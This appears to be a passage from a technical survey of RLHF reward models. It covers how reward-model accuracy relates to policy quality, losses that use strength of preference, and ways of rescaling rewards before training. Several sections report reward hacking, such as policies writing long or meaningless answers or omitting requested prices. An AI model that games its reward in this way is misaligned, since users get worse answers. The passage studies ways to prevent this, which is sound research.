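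Benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-N, which used answers from the same policy that PPO started from. Poor ranking of that policy's answers therefore probably did not cause the failures in PPO, although the prompts differed. At least two other explanations remain. The mismatched reward models may have given reward differences of the wrong size, or they may have ranked answers correctly at first and then made more mistakes as the policy changed.

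Differences in reward scale could also have contributed. The main runs used a KL penalty weight of 0.05 for every reward model, so those with larger rewards could have let the policy move further from the reference policy. The team repeated the runs that used mismatched reward models, lowering the weight to 0.0325, and got the same result. For a given reward model, that change is equivalent to multiplying its rewards by about 1.5, but the scales of different reward models may differ by more than that.

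Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to train their own reward model from the same lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

### Judges that give a verdict instead of a reward

Generative reward models are language models that read two answers and write which one is better, often after an explanation. They don't have to give either answer a number, so there may be no margins for training to use. Their accuracy can still be a poor guide to the resulting policy.

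In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes. The team used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight tests improved from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed during training with RRM-32B.

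Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but gives the bullet points as its reason. A policy trained by this judge could learn to write bullet points without its replies becoming more sympathetic. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger language model, compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations. Across the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

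They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a judge gives both the right verdict and the right reasons, and compared how well fidelity and accuracy predict the policies' average results. The published correlation coefficients match a set of seven training runs, including one with RRM-32B. The table also gives the correlations recalculated without that run.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven runs | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, seven runs | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
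|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The low correlations for accuracy come mostly from a single run, which collapsed. That run still matters, because a collapse is what a developer most wants to foresee, and accuracy did not indicate it. The fidelity score did, but one collapse is too few to show that the score would predict others. Two of the other six judges were also trained with the team's own method, which teaches judges to match reference explanations. The fidelity score therefore measures the quality that the method was designed to improve.

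More accurate judges sometimes led to slightly worse policies even without a collapse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a judge using only the correctness of its verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with this judge averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained with the original Qwen3-8B.

#### Good evaluators that train poorly

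In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied the problem in creative writing. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its verdicts. "Thinking" judges generated reasoning before a verdict, while "Answer-Only" judges output the verdict immediately.

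The Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used both kinds in online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers for the judge to compare. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained with Thinking judges also fell further from their peaks by the end of training, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the others.

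The same reversal appeared within the training of a single Thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Training a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge did raise both its accuracy, from about 60% to more than 80%, and the policy's peak rating. But by step 460 of policy training, that policy's rating had fallen from 803 to 501, below the 542 of the policy that used the untrained judge.

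Online DPO uses only which answer the judge prefers, so errors in the size of reward differences can't explain any of these results. Raychev and colleagues point out that pairs differ in how much they change the policy, so it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong as well as how many. The judge also has to assess new kinds of answers as the policy changes, while the accuracy test used a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers didn't measure how much either factor contributed.

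The Answer-Only judges' advantage may also be partly an artefact of the gold evaluator, which is an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family and may share their biases. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred those trained by Answer-Only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too near half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated policy trained by an Answer-Only judge began with the same line, so high ratings didn't guarantee variety. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned first, so the study can't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train with.

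### Properties that vary together

Existing reward models usually differ in more than one respect. The nine in the PPE experiment came from several developers and differed in training data and underlying language model. They ranged from 7 billion to 340 billion parameters, and the largest led to the lowest-rated policy. A correlation across these models can't separate the effect of accuracy from those of the other differences.

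The starting model and training data of Malik and colleagues' reward models affected both their benchmark scores and whether they suited the policy in PPO, so comparing accuracy with policy quality can mislead. If the best-matched reward models also happen to be the most accurate, accuracy will seem to predict good policies even if the match is responsible for them. Accuracy will seem to predict very little if the most accurate reward models are badly matched, as some were in this experiment.

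Reward variance, calibration and spacing can vary with accuracy in the same way, and none of these four studies tested reward variance or the calibration of individual margins as a rival predictor in its main comparisons. To isolate the effect of margins, researchers would have to change the distances between a reward model's rewards without changing its ranking of the answers, then train policies with a method that uses those distances.

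## Reward models trained on how strongly people prefer an answer

Researchers have tried to give reward models direct information about how large their reward differences should be, rather than have the models infer it from ordinary labels. They have asked annotators to rate how strongly they prefer an answer, timed their decisions, or asked how much money a better answer would be worth to them. Most of the results are about accuracy, a few are about the size of reward differences, and even fewer are about policies trained on the rewards.

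### Adding ratings to the loss

For the Llama 2 chatbots, Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and then rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the team added these ratings to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The loss stays high until the reward difference is well above the number m, which is larger for stronger preferences. The team found that adding m improved the accuracy of their helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart.

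The ratings contained information about how strong each preference was. On held-out helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better" pairs. If annotator noise caused all the disagreements, these rates would correspond to Bradley-Terry margins of about 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

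*Llama 2* argues that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chatbot, but its evidence for the added term is about accuracy. For most versions of the chatbot, the team used the reward model only to pick the best of several answers, and then fine-tuned on that answer. Only the order of the rewards mattered until they added PPO.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared Meta's loss with a simpler one that uses the rating as a weight:

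loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a pair rated 3 counts as much as three copies of a pair rated 1.

For one pair rated "much better", the table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as the margin between them grows.

| Current margin | Ordinary loss | Subtracting m = 3 | Weighting by m = 3 |
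|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Weighting mostly strengthens the correction when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Subtracting m adds little to that correction, but it keeps widening the reward difference long after the order is right.

The two losses are also lowest at different margins when annotators disagree. Suppose 75% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour the first answer, and every annotator reports a strength of 3. The ordinary loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which matches the log-odds, and so is the weighted loss, because all the labels have the same weight. The loss that subtracts the strength from the margin is lowest at 3.7, which would normally predict a 98% preference. If the minority reported a strength of only 1, the best margin under the weighted loss would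 rise to 2.2, because each majority label would count three times as much as a minority one.

To subtract m, the developer therefore has to choose its values in the reward model's units, even though annotators described their preferences only in words. Doubling every m would raise the best margin in the example from 3.7 to 6.7, but it wouldn't change the best margin under the weighted loss.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each of the three losses on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They started either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a version of it that they had trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

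| Starting model | Ordinary loss | Subtracting m | Weighting by m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Version trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting led to the highest accuracy in both cases, but by only about a percentage point. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. With the first starting model, weighting raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 96.0%.

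The team used their best reward model to train a chatbot that scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. That was the top score at the time, but they trained a chatbot with only one reward model, so the result doesn't show which of the three losses leads to better chatbots.

#### How far annotators agree about strength

Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate most pairs. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw ratings, which the team describe as moderate.

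They then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but much of that rise was inevitable because the procedure removes disagreement. The pairs with an average near zero were the best examples of answers that deserve nearly equal rewards, so the resulting dataset is more useful for learning which answer is better than for learning how small a margin can be.

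Comparing answers side by side revealed differences that separate scores did not show. The same annotators also scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, they still consistently preferred one answer.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues introduced alongside the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), only needs a signal of which of two preferences is stronger, not a number for the strength of each. One possible signal is response time, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. Others are the annotator's own rating and agreement among annotators.

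Raw response times are hard to compare. A slow reader may take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one, and longer answers take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore divides the comparisons into groups, called strata, within which response times should be comparable. A stratum might contain one annotator's comparisons of texts of similar length.

Within each stratum, the method ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an artificial item with a margin of 0 at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The probability that an item comes next in the ranking is

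e^(its margin) / (sum of e^(margin) over the items not yet ranked).

The bottom item pushes the model toward positive margins, which rank the preferred answer first. The order of the other items trains the model on which margins should be larger. If a stratum contains only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose a stratum contains a strong preference and a weak one. If the reward model gives the strong one a margin of 2 and the weak one a margin of 1, the loss is 0.72. If it swaps the margins, the loss is 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss would total 0.44 in both cases.

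#### Simulated judges

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial items with known true values. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five strata, and the simulated response times ran at a different speed in each stratum. They simulated three kinds of judge. The first always chose the better item, and the second chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The third followed a drift-diffusion model, a theory from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. This process determines both the choice and the time taken.

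As a control, the researchers shuffled the response times among the comparisons, which removed the information about preference strength but kept the training method the same. The table gives averages over 100 runs. PDC measures the distances between the rewards.

| Simulated judge | Measure | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Accuracy | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
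| Always correct | PDC | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Bradley-Terry | Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | PDC | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion | Accuracy | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Drift-diffusion | PDC | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Information about preference strength improved both the reward distances and the order of the answers. Shuffling the response times made both worse than they were with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so the improvement came from the response times and not from the new loss alone. Ranking all the comparisons together instead of within strata also gave worse results than Bradley-Terry.

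The paper says ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Interpolating between its published results gives the same range for accuracy and about 58% to 76% for PDC. The full dataset had only 50 comparisons, though, so ResponseRank needed roughly 8 to 20 fewer. The comparisons were also simulated, with response time designed to be informative.

#### Human judges

The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of language-model answers with four human annotations per pair. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated each experiment 30 times. Because they had no true values for these answers, they could test the order of the rewards but not PDC.

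| Training method | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank, random strengths | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, annotator agreement | 55.6 |

Using response time to measure preference strength worked no better than assigning strengths at random. The recorded time also included rating several qualities and giving reasons, and its correlation with agreement among annotators was only −0.05. Ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. These ratings were also hard to use because a third of the comparisons could not be paired with a differently rated one from the same annotator.

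Training on agreement among annotators added 3 points and matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several annotations per pair, and the Bradley-Terry model used only one. With four annotations per pair, labeling 70% of the pairs takes 2.8 times as many annotations.

The additional annotations don't explain the whole improvement. When the team gave the Bradley-Terry model the same information as target probabilities, its score changed by −0.4 to +0.5 points, depending on how they calculated the targets. Ranking the comparisons evidently made better use of the annotations. The improvement was concentrated in safety, mathematics and questions with several correct answers. Those questions are the part of RewardBench 2 that partly measures the spacing between rewards, so the spacing may have improved too.

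On held-out MultiPref pairs, some of the apparent improvement from training on preference strength came from less overfitting. With the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy was 74.2% after two passes through the data but 70.9% after three. Even with random strengths, accuracy was 72.2% after three passes.

#### Trained policies

Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies only on small control tasks, three with simulated robots and one with a car merging onto a motorway. They took the strength of each preference from the true difference in reward between two sequences of actions, so these tests show the effect of near-perfect information about strength, without the difficulty of getting it from people.

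The experiments covered each task at four noise levels, with five runs per setting. The ResponseRank policy finished with the higher average reward in 12 of the 16 settings, but most of the confidence intervals overlap, and it did worse on one of the robot tasks at the higher noise levels.

The motorway task is the most relevant to margins. The two kinds of reward model had almost the same accuracy there (84.3% for ResponseRank and 84.5% for Bradley-Terry without noise), yet the ResponseRank policy did better at every noise level. We would expect this if better spacing helped training. But the differences were small (without noise, the final reward was 12.1 for ResponseRank and 11.6 for Bradley-Terry), and the researchers leave tests on language-model policies to future work.

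### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that labels that record only which answer is better are not enough, however many there are. They prove that no training method using only such labels can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a question about style. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while another cares more about style and prefers model 2. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical labels. A training method that uses only the labels must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

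The theorem is about the worst case. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, the labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training does involve trade-offs, because 27% of the 100 held-out pairs they tracked during DPO training ended with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their argument, but imperfect generalisation could also raise the loss on some pairs.

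Bradley-Terry training tries to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how much annotators disagree, which requires disagreement to reflect importance. Whitfill and Slocum consider two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake from an answer and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the two corrections would get similar reward margins, although the second matters far more. Asking more annotators would not reveal the difference.

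#### The willingness-to-pay data

Their alternative is to ask annotators for the most they would be happy to pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to predict the amount w by minimising

(r_chosen − r_rejected − w)².

They also give a version for DPO, called CDPO, which trains the policy directly on the amounts. They prove that this approach finds the developer's preferred model if the amounts are truthful and cover every answer, and if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the annotator.

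Five annotators provided amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which became the CardinalPrefs dataset. Some used dollars, while others valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They reported that naming an amount made each comparison 6 to 10% longer. For a question about data structures, one annotator valued getting a full answer instead of a spreadsheet error message at 6.34. For a question about the phrase "nuclear family", the preferred answer was only slightly more formal and informative, and the improvement had a value of 0.13.

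CDPO predicted the amounts on held-out pairs with a mean squared error 56% lower than ordinary DPO's. So the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn, but CDPO's advantage is unsurprising because it trains on the same kind of amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the data contradict the Bradley-Terry model because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weaker, because the model only assumes logistic noise in how people judge a given pair. The distribution of amounts across pairs depends on which pairs the researchers chose, and it can have any shape.

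#### Results with trained models

The most direct test used two simplified models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO then each set a mixture of the two models. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, with ties counted as correct for both. This supports the claim that data on how strongly people prefer an answer helps with trade-offs between prompts. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

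A larger experiment fine-tuned Mistral-7B on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. CDPO received the exact difference in gold reward, while DPO received only the sign. CDPO's average gold reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after 14,000. The same gold model supplied the differences and scored the results, so the experiment shows how valuable perfect information about reward differences can be. The two methods' losses also have different shapes, and the researchers compared them at the same β, not at the same KL divergence.

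Training on the human amounts gave smaller differences.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in the right order | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

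The first five rows use the reward implied by how much training changed each answer's probability. CDPO does better on the pairs that annotators considered important, as the theory predicts, and worse on style. But both methods order the pairs barely better than chance overall. CDPO's unweighted result also varied from 34% to 65% depending on β, so differences of 3 or 4 points are hard to trust. The Arena-Hard win rate rose by more than half, but this was only 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars.

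### People use scales and money differently

A wealthy annotator might offer $10 for an improvement that another would offer $1 for, even if both care about it equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes this difference if one annotator's amounts are always ten times the other's.

The division can also remove real differences. Suppose one annotator mostly sees medical questions and another mostly sees poems. If improvements to medical answers really are worth more, dividing by each annotator's standard deviation puts both sets on the same scale and hides that difference. The division also can't correct for annotators who space their values differently. One might value a small, a medium and a large improvement at 1, 2 and 3, and another at 1, 5 and 50. Dividing each annotator's values by a constant can't make the two sets match.

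The annotators in CardinalPrefs didn't actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but people have much less experience paying for a better paragraph than for ordinary goods. On a small shared set, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time, and the paper doesn't separate agreement about the amount from agreement about which answer was better.

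The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so it doesn't require comparing different people. But a developer who wants to combine strengths of preference from five annotators has to decide how much one person's strong preference should count against another's, because the data can't determine this.

ResponseRank relies less on a shared scale, because it can rank each annotator's preferences separately. These rankings still provide some of the information that the theorem shows ordinary labels lack. For example, they can show that an annotator's preference on a medical question is stronger than their preference on a question about style. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such rankings determine all the relative distances between answers. But annotators still have to be consistent about which of their preferences are stronger, and in MultiPref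 neither stated strength nor response time gave a clear improvement.

### Strength estimated by a reward model

Some methods use a reward model's own margins instead of asking people how strongly they prefer an answer. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the number m in Meta's loss according to the reward model's confidence, to save the cost of human ratings. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the margins to decide which pairs to keep.

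One method trains an initial reward model on ordinary labels and uses it to calculate each pair's Preference Difference, the absolute difference between the rewards of the two answers. It then trains a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences. The labels still record only which answer was preferred.

Their theoretical argument compares the loss from a single label with the loss averaged over many annotators. For one pair, the two losses differ by (1 − p) × margin, where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen answer. They conclude that the difference is smallest when p is high and similar across pairs, but they treat p and the margin as unrelated. Under Bradley-Terry, p equals σ(margin), so the difference is zero for a tied pair, largest at a margin of about 1.3, and small again for very large margins. The argument therefore doesn't justify removing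 nearly tied pairs in particular.

The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, used PPO to train policies against those reward models, and asked GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table shows the win rates.

| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large differences |
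|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The results for both kinds of subset are the best among several sizes, chosen on the same test prompts. That gives the subsets an advantage over the full dataset, and with Mistral-7B, training on even a random subset did 4.5 points better than training on all the data. That advantage doesn't explain why filtered subsets also beat random subsets of the same size in nearly every comparison.

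The reward models' accuracy was similar with and without filtering. The average predicted probability of the preferred answer, which the paper calls calibrated accuracy, rose with filtering. This number would also rise if every margin became larger, so it doesn't show that the margins became more accurate. Larger margins could also have improved the policies by letting PPO move them further from their starting point for the same KL penalty.

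Reward differences from the initial model are weaker evidence of preference strength than human ratings would be, because the model was trained on the same labels it then filters. A large difference means the model assigns a high probability to one answer being preferred, perhaps because the pair fits a common pattern in the data, but people may still consider the improvement trivial.

Filtering may have helped simply by removing bad labels. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest differences, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. Filtering also raised the win rate with DPO, which doesn't use the reward model's margins. GPT-4 also judged the final policies, so part of the improvement may come from training on labels it agreed with.

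## Rescaling rewards before policy training

Before training the policy, a developer can pass every reward through a curve that always rises. This changes the margins but keeps the order of the answers, and so the reward model's accuracy. Any consistent difference between the resulting policies must come from the size of the rewards. If Sun and colleagues are right that order alone is enough, the choice of curve shouldn't matter for finding good answers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ask whether some curves nevertheless produce better policies than others in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

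### Changing the scale and the zero point

The mildest changes multiply all the rewards by a constant or subtract a constant from them, which preserves their relative spacing. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, divided the rewards by a running standard deviation while training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO. The scaling made little difference to the course of training. In their ordinary PPO runs, the reward kept rising even though people and GPT-4 didn't judge the answers to be better, and the policy settled into longer answers with fixed patterns.

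The team subtracted the average reward, divided by the standard deviation and capped the result at a set limit in each direction. Tighter limits helped more. With a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, about three quarters of normally distributed rewards would sit at one of the limits, so the policy would learn little more than whether an answer was above or below average. Training was steadier for a while, but the same warning signs kept growing. Only a penalty on KL divergence or on the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, kept training stable for long.

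Zheng and colleagues also noticed that a reward model trained for 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step model. They conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model. Shorter training may have left the margins too small, but the reward model also supplied the starting weights for PPO's value network, which predicts rewards, so the cause is unclear.

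In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five answers to each prompt from the starting policy and subtracted their average reward from the reward of every new answer to that prompt. This leaves the margins between answers to the same prompt unchanged, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty stays the same. It could still help PPO in practice, because the value network no longer has to learn how well the starting policy does on each prompt.

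The resulting policies did better than ordinary PPO. On about 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of comparisons and lost 14.7%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and human annotators decided the ones where it was inconsistent or called a tie. A separate reward model scored the contrastive policy's answers higher 74.0% of the time on summarisation, but only 54.4% and 51.8% of the time on two dialogue datasets.

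These gains may not come from the zero point. Shen and colleagues found that dividing by a running standard deviation hindered learning, because the standard deviation kept growing and the rewards shrank. They instead multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that restored the average size of the original reward. If the original rewards average 5 and the contrastive ones 0.5, this factor is 10, and every margin grows tenfold. Unless β also rises, the policy can then move much further from its starting point. They chose checkpoints by their reward on validation prompts and did not match the KL divergence of the policies they compared.

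### Diminishing returns above a reference answer

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive their transformation from a definition of what training should achieve. They call an answer good if judges would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. The ideal policy writes the same answers as the starting policy, but favours those that are likely to be good:

new probability ∝ starting probability × P(good)^(1/β).

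Ordinary KL-penalised training produces this policy if the reward is the logarithm of P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gives

new reward = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. The researchers call this the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation.

Suppose that judges prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the original rewards multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers.

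Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

new reward = σ(r − r_ref),

which is the predicted probability that the answer beats the reference. By default, PAR averages this over ten reference answers from the starting policy, although a single one worked about as well.

| Margin over the reference | −6 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
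|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC reward | −6.00 | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.002 |
| PAR reward | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Under PAR, raising the margin from 1 to 3 adds 0.22 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045. LSC also flattens out above the reference, but not below it. Improving a very poor answer from −6 to −3 adds almost 3 to the LSC reward but only 0.045 to the PAR reward. The policy therefore gains most from improving its worst answers under LSC and from improving answers close to the reference under PAR.

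#### The comparison at equal KL divergence

Wang and colleagues tested LSC with small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards for each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". They trained policies with PPO at several values of β. They then plotted win rates against KL divergence from the starting policy, so a policy couldn't look better just because it had moved further from it.

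LSC gave higher win rates than the original rewards at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and the language model PaLM 2. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it may share some of their errors, but PaLM 2 provides a more independent check. At about the same KL divergence, the LSC policy wrote fewer answers with very low or very high rewards. It also relied less on writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models favoured.

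Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid curve made no difference, as the theory predicts. Using the curve without the reference made the policy worse. Comparison data don't fix a zero point for each prompt, so without a reference the curve flattens at an arbitrary level. It may flatten before the answers are good on some prompts and never flatten on others.

The largest improvements came from policies trained to be both helpful and harmless, but these are weaker evidence about margins. The researchers added the two transformed rewards together, which favours answers that do well on both qualities. For example, one answer might beat the reference 90% of the time on each quality, and another 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The original rewards add up to the same total for both answers, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. Adding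 transformed rewards can therefore change the order of the answers. This reordering is also why this version improved best-of-N sampling, which a change in margins alone could not have done.

### Preference As Reward against other methods

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, an open language model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Their reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The length-adjusted win rate is against the starting policy on the test set AlpacaEval 2.0. The other score is from MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations and is marked out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for both.

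| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Divided by the running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (Minmax) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
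| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

With the original reward, the policy learned to write long or meaningless answers. In a later experiment, a policy trained on the original reward was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It described the Caribbean's beaches at length and gave no prices. Two other methods that change how the reward model is trained, ODIN and a penalty on large rewards, also ended with win rates of zero.

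Minmax came within four percentage points of PAR, although it changes only the zero point and the scale. At any moment in training, its rewards have the same relative spacing as rewards divided by the standard deviation, yet the Minmax policy won 67% of comparisons and the policy trained on the other rewards won almost none. The main difference is that Minmax divides by a larger number. If the rewards so far span eight standard deviations, Minmax's margins are an eighth as large as those from dividing by the standard deviation, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by eight.

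Much of the improvement in this experiment probably came from the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The researchers used a very low β of 0.005. When they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test with the original reward, the policy's reward fell and its win rate rose. PAR also changes the balance, because the sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter, which shrinks every margin at least fourfold. LSC keeps at least half of each margin between answers that score below the reference, as most of the starting policy's answers do. At the same β, LSC therefore lets the policy move much further than PAR does, so its poor result here doesn't contradict that of Wang and colleagues, who adjusted β.

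PAR's flattened rewards can still move a policy far from its starting point if β is low enough. The 0.045 gained by moving from a margin of 3 to a margin of 6 multiplies the optimal policy's odds by about 2.5 when β is 0.05, but by about 8,000 when β is 0.005. The resistance to reward hacking that Fu and colleagues report therefore applies to runs of the length they tested. When they trained for a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of Minmax and WARM fell. They plotted the results against the number of training examples rather than KL divergence, so it's not clear whether PAR achieved a higher win rate at the same KL divergence or kept the policy closer to its starting point.

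#### Other models and training methods

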